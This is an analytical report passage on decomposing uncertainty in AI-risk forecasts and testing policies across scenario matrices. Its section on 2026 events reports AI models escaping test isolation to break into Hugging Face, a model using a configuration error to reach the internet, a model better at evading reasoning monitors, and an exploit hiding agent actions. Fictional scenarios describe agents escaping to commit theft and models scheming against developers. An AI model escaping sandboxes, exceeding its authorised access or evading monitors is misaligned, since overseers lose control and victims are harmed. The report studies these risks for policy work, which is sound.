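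Tadepalli compares his efficiency return with estimates from four other papers but gives no variance shares for any of them. Their central values run from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above one. A forecaster who trusted that range would expect the efficiency condition to hold nearly always. The remaining uncertainty would come mostly from the inputs to capability, and Tadepalli's top-ranked driver would rank lower.

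### Economists' disagreement about the effects of AI

A survey of economists comes closer to decomposing a scenario matrix. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked people how likely each was and what would happen to the American economy under it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, gives the sample as 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026.

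On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their estimates varied a good deal, with a quarter of them putting the slow scenario at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more.

Karger and colleagues concluded that people disagree about the economy mainly because they differ over what highly capable AI would do to it. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement comes from disagreement about AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the institute's figure, from a social media thread, that only 5.2% of the variance lies between the scenarios. The quotation doesn't give an outcome or a year, and the share presumably differs between, say, growth in 2030 and wealth inequality in 2050.

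The published medians show why such a share would be small. For 2050, the median economist expects annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid AI progress. If one forecaster held both views and gave rapid progress a 14% chance, she would expect growth of about 2.3% in the other scenarios. That gap contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1.16², or about 0.16 squared percentage points, to the total variance. But the 80% interval for growth after rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%, which implies a variance of roughly 5.5 within that scenario and contributes 0.77 after weighting by its 14% probability. The gap between scenarios therefore makes up less than 18% of the total variance, and including the uncertainty within the slow and moderate scenarios would reduce that share further. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50% would not increase the share, because it would add even more of the variance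 within that scenario.

The survey design is the first of three reasons to read the result cautiously. Respondents gave ranges, rather than single figures, only for their overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. This hides any difference between the two. For growth in labour productivity by 2050, the median forecasts are 2% under slow progress, 3% under moderate and 4% under rapid. If the scenarios are weighted by the economists' average probabilities, merging the first two removes almost half of the variance between scenarios. For 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question and the year, no combined scenario could make the answers consistent.

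Karger and colleagues also acknowledge, in a passage quoted on the blog Bayesian Investor, that two people who both chose the rapid scenario may have pictured quite different AI systems. If one imagined an excellent office assistant and the other a large number of automated scientists, they disagree about AI, but the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economics.

The study's most important limitation for a scenario matrix is how it treats governance. The scenarios specify only what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use. Any uncertainty about regulation therefore falls within each scenario, mixed with uncertainty about demographics, trade wars and how quickly companies reorganise. The study shows that a matrix with only capability rows could miss most of the variation in an economic forecast, but not how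 much of the missing variation a governance axis would capture.

Forecasts also vary depending on who makes them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by many of the same researchers, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A decomposition that uses only the average expert's numbers leaves out the disagreement between experts.

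### Attitudes to AI regulation

On the societal side, the nearest equivalent is a study of public opinion, which is at best one influence on governance. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. It fitted a Bayesian network, a model in which each answer depends on certain other answers, and calculated Sobol′ indices for several attitudes.

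Among the drivers of support for legal requirements on AI, people's opinion of the EU's AI rules has the largest index, at 33%, followed by voting intention at 13% and recent exposure to AI in the media at 12%. Age, income and education are each below 1%. Whether people had heard of the EU rules depended mostly on their interest in AI, which has an index of 70%.

These percentages need to be read with care because the answers are related. People who are interested in AI also search for information about it, so the shares overlap. For awareness of the EU rules, they add up to about 176%.

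The indices also seem too large to be shares of the total variance, which is how Cremaschi and colleagues define them. In their results, the probability of having heard of the EU rules rises from 7% among people with no interest in AI to 40% among the very interested. Even if half the population were at each extreme, that difference could explain only about 16% of the variance in a yes-or-no answer, far short of 70%. The same check reduces the 33% for opinions of the EU rules to between 4% and 5%. The published figures are probably shares of the variation that the network can predict from the other answers, and the ranking may still be right within that part.

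Support for legal requirements varied little, because 90% of respondents wanted them, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Support was 93% among those who thought the EU rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. An analyst filling in a governance axis would learn little from such a broad question. A question people disagree on, such as whether to ban training more powerful models, would be more useful, and so would evidence on how often public opinion changes what governments do.

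### The missing joint decomposition

No published study appears to estimate how much of the uncertainty in AI risk comes from technical drivers and how much from governance drivers. This omission matters because adding a governance driver can change how the technical drivers rank.

Tadepalli's model makes this easy to demonstrate. He suggests that a government could prevent an explosion by capping efficiency progress so that the efficiency return stays at or below one. At his baseline, this would take a reduction of only about 6%. Suppose that governments impose an effective cap with a probability of 50%, regardless of the other inputs. (The 50% is invented.) An explosion then happens in 24.5% of draws instead of 49%. Learning whether the cap exists moves the forecast to either 0% or 49%, so the cap's first-order index is

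$$\frac{0.245^2}{0.245 \times 0.755} \approx 32\%$$

The index for efficiency progress falls from 45% to 15%. The cap would rank first at any probability above about 32%, even though the technology has not changed.

The economists' survey allows a small joint decomposition of technical and policy drivers, though for growth rather than catastrophe. Karger and colleagues also asked about the effects of six economic policies and how likely the United States was to adopt them. The median economist thought a retraining programme would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, and gave it a 10% chance of adoption. The programme therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.0009 squared percentage points, to the variance in growth. The difference between rapid AI progress and the other scenarios contributes about 0.04, more than forty times as much. But retraining is a modest policy, and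 this comparison doesn't show how much a treaty that stops the largest training runs would contribute.

For catastrophe, researchers have had a suitable structure for ten years. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how several failures combine to cause an accident. Their catastrophe requires six conditions at once:

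- Superintelligence through self-improving AI is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Parts of the tree connect to interventions such as review boards for risky research and funding for safety work, so it covers both technical and governance drivers. It leaves out probabilities because many were too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

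If probabilities were added, the usual ranking by first-order index would understate the importance of each condition. Suppose the six conditions were independent and each had an even chance. The catastrophe would then have a probability of 1 in 64, and each condition would have a first-order index of only 1.6%. More than 90% of the variance would be interaction, because knowing that one condition holds barely helps predict the outcome while the other five are uncertain. Each condition's total-effect index would be about 51%, which better reflects its importance, since removing any one condition would prevent the catastrophe.

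A real joint decomposition would need a complete scenario matrix for one harm and date, including how each governance state depends on technical progress. A single panel should fill in every cell, and researchers should publish each panelist's answers so that readers can tell disagreement between panelists from each panelist's own uncertainty. To guide policy, the questions would have to be about the effect of imposing a measure. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to stress-test influential AI models with transparent sensitivity analyses and to compare the models' predictions with what happens. They could also collect these forecasts and repeat the exercise.

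The biological-risk study is probably the quickest place to start, because it already covers half of a two-by-two matrix of AI capability and safeguards. The same experts would also need to estimate the risk in the two cases where AI lacks the dangerous capability, and the probability of each of the four combinations. Five more questions per expert would be enough for a first decomposition of one AI risk.

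## When technical progress and governance affect each other

The pace of AI progress and the strength of governance are likely to affect each other, although the invented three-by-three table has so far treated them as independent. Rapid progress can alarm governments into imposing controls, such as limits on chips or training runs, that slow it down. It can also persuade governments that they must not fall behind a rival, leading them to fund projects that speed it up.

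Adding the effect of progress on governance to the table changes only the governance weights in the rows for slow and accelerating progress. The nine risks stay the same, as do the probabilities of slow, steady and accelerating progress (0.25, 0.5 and 0.25). Under steady progress, the weights for weak, national and international governance stay at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Version | Governance weights, slow progress | Governance weights, accelerating progress | Average risk, accelerating progress | Total risk |
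|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 19.6% | 7.85% |
| Acceleration weakens governance | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Acceleration strengthens governance | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 12.4% | 6.1% |

The total is one and a half times as high in the second version as in the third, mostly because of the cell that combines accelerating progress with weak governance. That cell carries a 30% risk, and its probability is 17.5% in the second version and 2.5% in the third.

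The overall probability of weak governance hardly differs, at 42.5% and 37.5%. A team could therefore estimate each axis correctly and still get the total wrong by multiplying the two sets of probabilities as though they were independent. It would report about 8% instead of the correct 9.2%, and 7.5% instead of the correct 6.1%.

A forecaster who thinks the two dependent versions are equally likely gets a total of about 7.7%, close to the original figure. Dependence still matters, because finding out which version is true would move her forecast by about 1.6 points.

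### How companies and governments responded in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test which version is closer to the truth. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026), a Russian news report, the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and some of their tasks were deliberately unsolvable. They found flaws in OpenAI's systems, got online and searched Hugging Face's servers for data that would help with the tasks.

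In August, OpenAI paused some training of its most powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing both development and release because of security and alignment concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards at this level, so in this case greater capability leads to tighter control by design.

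Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a broader push within the industry to slow development until safety measures catch up.

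President Trump, by contrast, declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", his name for AI, in November, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The federal Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October, is meant to keep America in the lead.

These events show that a company can react to an incident within weeks, without a law. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, which brought the two pauses to a total of 25 days. If a developer's training compute normally grows 5x a year, losing 25 days of growth leaves it with about 10% less compute than it would have had. This is an upper limit because new chips keep arriving during a pause.

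Monitoring may have a larger effect. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% more compute than the monitored models use alone. If this applied to all of a developer's computing power, it would offset 41 days' growth, more than both pauses together. But neither monitoring nor the pauses would move the world from the accelerating row of the table to the steady one.

The slowdown appears to have been temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it held back the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic for business customers. According to OpenAI's documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is the first the company has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests,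 the model is also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Some of the safeguards lasted beyond the pause. OpenAI resumed frontier training without internet access, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments and repairing the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

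By late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of training to strengthen security, but neither company announced a general halt. Keeping models internal would make the technical axis harder to observe, because public benchmarks would lag behind the laboratories' most advanced models.

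None of this shows what governance will look like in five years. A company can reverse its own pause at any time, and the pauses followed embarrassing incidents rather than technical progress itself. Faster progress without a visible incident might have brought no response. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies that signed September's voluntary accord have promised to appoint external auditors by the end of the year and to convene an oversight committee by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know how strict either will be. The midterm elections may matter more. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Engadget, 2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies.

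The evidence is weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 2026 counts as a year of accelerating progress and its mixture of regional laws comes closest to the national column. That combination has a weight of 0.25 if acceleration weakens governance and 0.4 if acceleration strengthens it. Someone who began with even odds on the two versions should now give the strengthening version a probability of 62%. The change should probably be smaller, because the weights describe governance over the whole forecast period rather than in its first year.

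### Conditional weights and the direction of cause

The simplest fix is to ask forecasters for a separate set of governance weights in each row, as the total-risk formula already allows. These weights are enough to calculate the total, whichever driver influences the other, but not enough to advise a government.

In the version where acceleration weakens governance, progress is accelerating in 41% of the worlds with weak governance but only 6% of those with international governance. This could be because acceleration undermines treaties or because treaties prevent acceleration, and the same probabilities fit both explanations. If acceleration undermines treaties, imposing a treaty wouldn't change the pace of progress, and the risk under it would average 2.75%. If treaties prevent acceleration, imposing one would also make acceleration rarer, and the risk would average 1.8%.

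The version where acceleration strengthens governance is even easier to misread. National rules cut the risk roughly in half in every row, but the average risk is 6.6% in worlds with national governance and 7.1% in worlds with weak governance. The averages are close because governments in this version adopt stronger rules mainly when progress is already dangerous. To measure the effect of governance, the analyst has to compare cells within a row, or average every column using the same row probabilities.

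If the rows describe the technical progress that would occur under the default policy, a treaty that slows progress does not move the world to a different row. The risk in the treaty cell then includes the benefit of slowing down.

### Matrices with periods and branching points

Conditional weights still compress several years into one step. Over those years, progress may cause an incident, the incident may lead to controls, and the controls may slow progress until they collapse. An analyst can represent this sequence with one matrix for each period, with weights that depend on the cell the world occupied in the previous period. There are nine possible paths over one period, 81 over two and 729 over three, so in practice a team follows only a few and splits them at events that change the outlook.

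The Centre for Future Generations took a similar approach in its written scenarios. Those with similar early trajectories share the same opening text until a distinctive event separates them. The Diplomacy and Arms Race families start with the same growth in compute and the same pace of automation in AI research until 2027. Governments respond differently in each family, much as they do in the two dependent versions of the table.

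In the Diplomacy storyline by Özcan and colleagues, the fictional company FrontierAI releases an AI agent, Nova, in September 2027. Copies of Nova escape to rented servers and make about $140,000, mostly through scams and cryptocurrency theft, before the company shuts them down. The US president asks companies to pause further deployments, and compute growth slows. Governments agree to jointly fund safety research, and work on more capable models then resumes.

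In February 2029 a second company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and calls for a ban that would also cover models used only inside companies. The American and Chinese leaders restrict public releases and ban open models trained with more than $10^{27}$ operations, but they leave internal development alone because neither trusts the other to stop.

The story then splits again, this time mainly for technical reasons. In the Licensed Utopia ending, researchers learn to detect when a model is deceptive, solve the problem of models that scheme against their developers, and give governments a basis for a licensing treaty. In Unstable Pause, safety research falls behind, partly because the release ban keeps outside researchers from studying the most advanced models. By 2031 both governments are making exceptions to the ban to keep up with each other. The same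 agreement therefore leads to very different risks, which a matrix with a single column for "US–China agreement" would average together.

In Arms Race, capability has the opposite effect on policy. A demonstration that FrontierAI's model can find unknown software flaws persuades the president to start a secret project with the leading laboratories. China discovers the project, pools its companies' computing power and later steals American models. Somebody eventually proposes a pause, but it fails because neither side can verify it.

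In the real incident of July 2026, as in the Nova breach, AI agents escaped and broke into other people's systems, but the president responded differently than in Diplomacy. An analyst who had put a branching point at "first serious escape by AI agents" would have needed at least two branches after it, one leading to government restrictions and another to temporary action by companies.

In "Plan A", the main scenario of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the deal a recommendation but treats most of what follows as a prediction, so the scenario is effectively a forecast conditional on one governance pathway. Four alternative plans describe other ways the United States could respond.

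Plan A belongs in the cell with a 6% risk in the invented table, since its world would have accelerated under the default policy. An observer could easily misclassify its progress as slow because there is no superintelligence for most of the 2030s, and so assign it the 1% risk for slow progress under international governance. Even then, progress is slow only in relative terms, as the economy grows at triple-digit rates in some years.

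Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the deal relies on joint control of new chips and inspection of the data centres that use them. The two countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. The planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips and estimate that a hidden project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to achieve a runaway acceleration.

That estimate depends heavily on how fast software improves in secret. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, after about four years the hidden chips could do as much as the entire stock could at the start. Treaties also expire or collapse for unrelated reasons, as the New START nuclear agreement did after the war in Ukraine began. The safety of a treaty cell therefore depends on how long the treaty has to last, which a matrix with a single period can't show.

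*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a largely sympathetic critique, argues that if the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had been no deal. The agreement pauses most software progress from about 2030, but computing power grows about 100x by 2033 and another 100x by 2040. By the planners' estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes a software-driven acceleration about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an acceleration that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks ($5^2 = 25$ times as fast). In 2040, it would take about 14 hours ($5^4 = 625$ times as fast).

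The 14-hour figure is hard to believe. One commenter objected that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a laboratory has. But the argument still holds if the figure is a few months, because that would leave governments much less time to react than a year would.

The planners propose that each country keep its data centres where the other can destroy them if it detects cheating. According to the critique, a government would be unlikely to carry out the threat, because by then much of the economy would depend on those machines. The critique's alternative is to freeze hardware and let software advance slowly, which leaves less unused computing power if the deal fails. But software leaks to secret projects more easily, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read.

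The invented table can show what is at stake. Suppose progress is set to accelerate, and a treaty would reduce the risk from 30% to 6% if it holds. Suppose also that a collapse would raise the risk to 45%, because of the accumulated compute. (The 45% is a new assumption.) If $q$ is the chance of collapse, the treaty reduces the risk when

$$6(1-q) + 45q < 30$$

which means when $q$ is below about 62%. If a collapse merely returned the risk to 30%, the treaty would help at any $q$ below 100%. The disagreement over Plan A is thus partly about how likely a collapse is and partly about how much worse it would make things, and an analyst needs a second period to include either.

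A scenario with branches can still leave out plausible ones. A reader of the Plan A announcement pointed out that it never has the US government take over the AI companies, although the government has the legal powers and political motives to do so.

### Shapley effects for drivers that move together

Dependence between the drivers also complicates ranking them. First-order indices of independent drivers can't add up to more than 100%. But in the version where acceleration weakens governance, the indices are 84% for technical progress and 37% for governance, a total of 121%. The shares overlap because a forecaster who learns that governance is weak also learns that progress is probably accelerating.

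*Shapley effects* divide the variance without overlap. They come from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley used the same idea to divide a joint gain among players. The analyst works out how much variance each driver removes when a forecaster learns it first, second and so on, and averages the results over every possible order. With only two drivers, the Shapley effect of governance, $Sh_G$, is the average of what it removes when she learns it first and when she already knows the technical state:

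$$Sh_G = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid G])}{\text{Var}(Y)} + \frac{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid T)]}{\text{Var}(Y)}\right)$$

As before, $Y$ is the risk in a cell, $T$ the technical state and $G$ the governance state.

| Version | Governance, learned first | Governance, learned second | Shapley effect of governance | Shapley effect of technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 33% | 26% | 74% |
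| Acceleration weakens governance | 37% | 16% | 27% | 73% |
| Acceleration strengthens governance | 5% | 53% | 29% | 71% |

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100% (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021). When the drivers are independent, each driver's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. The Shapley effect for governance is therefore its own 18% plus half of the 15% interaction.

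The three versions in the table describe very different worlds, with total risks from 6.1% to 9.2%, but their Shapley effects are almost identical. This is because Shapley effects can't separate interaction from dependence, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains. In the extreme case where governance had no influence on risk but always followed the pace of progress exactly, each driver would still get a 50% share.

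It is better to publish the "learned first" and "learned second" figures as well. If learning governance first removes 37% of the variance but learning it second removes only 16%, much of its apparent importance comes from what it reveals about progress. If the figures are 5% and 53%, governance matters a great deal, but its link with progress hides its effect. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with a similar pair of indices. It also covers models in which some combinations of inputs can't occur, which includes any pruned matrix. Deleting inconsistent cells usually makes the drivers dependent even if they were independent before.

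Nine drivers have 362,880 possible orders, so analysts sample orders at random. The algorithm in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) needs ten model runs per draw for nine drivers, about as many as the pick-freeze method. When drivers are dependent, however, analysts can't combine technical progress from one draw with governance from another, because the combination might hardly ever occur. They have to keep the known drivers fixed and redraw the others from their conditional probabilities. For accelerating progress in the second version, they draw governance with weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so the calculation needs the same conditional judgements as the total risk.

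## Testing policies against the matrix and revising it

To choose a policy, a government has to estimate how each option would turn out in every cell. Suppose a medium-sized country wants to protect its power, water and communications from AI-assisted attacks. It can't influence the pace of AI progress or whether the major powers sign a binding agreement, so those two drivers define the cells.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Under existing law, attacks would cause between $4 billion and $60 billion of damage, depending on the cell. Hardening the systems costs $10 billion and halves the damage. Restricting the use of AI in these sectors costs $20 billion and prevents three quarters of the damage. The table shows the total loss (cost plus damage) in billions of dollars.

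| Policy | Steady progress, agreement (20%) | Steady progress, no agreement (50%) | Accelerating progress, agreement (10%) | Accelerating progress, no agreement (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 4 | 8 | 12 | 60 |
| Hardening | 12 | 14 | 16 | 40 |
| Restriction | 21 | 22 | 23 | 35 |

One way to compare the policies is by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a cell than the best policy for that cell. With $L(a,c)$ for the loss from policy $a$ in cell $c$, and $b$ running over all the policies, the regret is

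$$R(a,c) = L(a,c) - \min_b L(b,c)$$

If progress accelerates without an agreement, restriction has the lowest loss, at 35. Regret is 25 for existing law and 5 for hardening.

| Policy | Average loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | **18** | 60 | 25 |
| Hardening | 19 | 40 | **8** |
| Restriction | 24.5 | **35** | 17 |

A different policy is best on each measure. Existing law has the lowest average loss because the damage is fairly small in three of the four cells. Restriction has the smallest worst-case loss. Hardening is never more than $8 billion worse than the best policy in a cell, though it isn't the best in any of them.

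The average is a sensible guide for a government that can absorb a $60 billion loss and makes many decisions of this kind. A government that such a loss would ruin has reason to look at the worst case. Regret doesn't depend on probabilities, so it is useful when officials can't agree on them. In this example, hardening costs $1 billion more on average than existing law, and many governments would pay that to cut the worst loss by $20 billion.

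A policy's regret, though, depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth policy that would lose only $20 billion if progress accelerates without an agreement, but $60 billion in every other cell. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers the smallest loss in that cell from $35 billion to $20 billion, which raises hardening's largest regret to $20 billion. Restriction's largest regret is still $17 billion, so restriction now looks better than hardening. An analyst who uses regret should leave out policies that no government would adopt.

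### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

The ranking by average loss depends heavily on the 20% probability of acceleration without an agreement. If that probability changes and the other three cells keep their relative weights, existing law has the lowest average loss below about 24%, hardening between 24% and 62%, and restriction above 62%. Officials therefore don't have to agree on an exact probability. An official who puts it at 30% and one who puts it at 55% should both choose hardening.

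*Robust decision making*, a method RAND researchers developed, extends this idea to models with many uncertain inputs. The analyst tests a proposed policy by running the model thousands of times over wide ranges of the inputs. She marks the runs in which the policy fails by a stated criterion, such as regret above $10 billion, and looks for what they have in common. She then changes the policy to address that weakness and repeats the process. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well over a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

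*Scenario discovery* is the search for what the failures have in common. Suppose existing law fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. In 180 of the 1,000 runs, AI time horizons double in under four months and there is no agreement, and existing law fails in 150 of those 180. These two conditions together cover 75% of the failures (150 of 200), and 83% of the runs that meet both are failures (150 of 180). Adding a third condition, such as anyone being able to download a leading model, might raise the 83% but would probably lower the 75%. The 50 failures that the two conditions miss may have a different cause and need a separate policy.

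Variance decomposition would show that the pace of progress matters, but scenario discovery shows how fast progress must be, and which other conditions must hold, before the policy fails. This gives planners a scenario to prepare for. The 20% of runs that fail is not a probability of failure, because the analyst deliberately chose wide input ranges, much as Tadepalli's 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The search also finds only failures that the model can produce, and a model of AI risk is likely to leave out some important ones.

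### Katzke's case for testing strategies across scenarios

Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends that people working on existential risk from AI evaluate strategies across several plausible futures because neither experts nor forecasters predict AI well. He cites an analysis of a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic analysed a different set of AI questions on Metaculus and thought that forecasters did better than that. The forecasts on the yes-or-no questions in their set had a *Brier score* of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

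Katzke presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most work only in some, so planners need to know which group of scenarios is more likely. In the invented example, they would ask forecasters whether the probability of acceleration without an agreement is above 24%. The answer would be much easier to act on than a general forecast of AI progress.

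Every score in the table is also a forecast, which limits the argument. If experts can't predict how fast AI will advance, they may be no better at predicting how much damage hardening would prevent in a world nobody has seen. A team should therefore vary the scores as well as the probabilities. For example, if hardening prevented only 40% of the damage, its average loss would rise from 19 to 20.8 and its largest regret from 8 to 11.

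Katzke also argues for considering drivers together. He crosses three AGI timelines (about five years, about 20 years and business as usual) with three views of how hard it is to make AI safe. Someone who generally prefers AGI to arrive later might prefer it sooner if safety turns out to be easy. Katzke also reviews a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, which had 486 possible combinations and mostly evaluated the law against each driver separately. Evaluating each driver separately is far more manageable, but it doesn't show when a preference depends on two drivers at once.

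A team also has to decide what counts as a good result. One option is to score policies against *threat models*, which describe how an existential catastrophe could happen. Katzke gives three cautions:

- Researchers don't yet know which threat models are both plausible and truly existential. A massive cyberattack would be terrible but would not by itself end humanity's future.
- Smaller disasters can still change the existential risk, in either direction. AI-generated misinformation could weaken society's ability to respond to other threats, while an accident could serve as a warning.
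- The policy that most reduces existential risk from AI may not have the best results overall. AI might help people deal with other existential risks, for instance, so delaying it could raise those.

The second caution is the hardest to fit into a matrix. A policy that prevents small accidents would score well in a table of accident losses, but it might also prevent the accident that would have led to a treaty. The analyst needs a matrix with more than one time period to include this effect.

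The alternative is to work from *theories of victory*, which describe how humanity could avoid a catastrophe. Katzke thinks it may be easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. He wants such a theory to keep reducing the risk over time, since a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. A policy that looks excellent in a matrix ending in 2035 can therefore still be inadequate in the long run.

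### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios for testing policy. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), began as work for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It sets two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. GO-Science says consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

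The June 2026 update separates job losses from AI adoption, because AI can be widely used without causing widespread unemployment. This brings the number of uncertainties to six. The update also moves constraints such as shortages of computing power into the capability driver. GO-Science rewrote all five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI compared with people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption and job losses, with most harms contained |
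| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly match closed ones, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks, and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are generally safe, but many office workers lose their jobs |
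| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with hidden goals that control critical systems |

Neither set includes new British government policies, so a department can add its own without counting them twice. GO-Science wants departments to ask how a policy would perform in each scenario and how they would need to adapt it. Departments can also test a plan against a sudden shock. The earlier edition also suggests *backcasting*, which means choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

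A retraining scheme for office workers shows how a stress test might work. In Slow Burn, few people need the scheme. In Augmented Growth, it helps people move into the many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, far more people apply, there are fewer jobs to train them for, and most AI profits go abroad, which could make the scheme harder to fund. A department might keep the scheme and prepare income support that it could introduce quickly if Transformation Economy seemed to be developing.

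The choice of scenarios limits what a test can reveal. Even the lowest capability score in the update means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so a department can't use the set to test how a plan would fare if progress stopped. The earlier edition had two scenarios with the highest capability score, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with 4. In the update, only Take-Off has the highest capability score, and in that scenario security and cooperation are weak and few countries and companies control the best systems. If a policy fails there, the department can't tell which of these conditions is responsible. It could write a variant of Take-Off in which AI systems stay under control and test the policy again.

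The earlier edition also lists some "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. These are plausible, but the scenarios don't show that they are low regret. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so there is no highly cooperative world to compare with the others. Calculating regret would also require knowing the cost of each action and its effect in each scenario.

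### RAND's crisis games

Scoring a policy in a cell usually means assuming that people will carry it out competently, which is doubtful in a crisis. RAND examines this with games in which players respond to an AI emergency. One of its reports synthesises 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios. In each game, advances in AGI outpace governance, and players decide what to do immediately and in the longer term. The report identifies the issues, capabilities and playbooks (plans prepared in advance) that players thought Europe would need.

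Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe a game in the same series. Ten to 16 people spend two hours, without preparation, playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learn that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

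Across four runs, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if they blamed China, but to work with China at once to lock down networks if they blamed a rogue AI. The government could hardly do both, and it could enormously regret its choice if it acted before it knew who was responsible. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack much faster.

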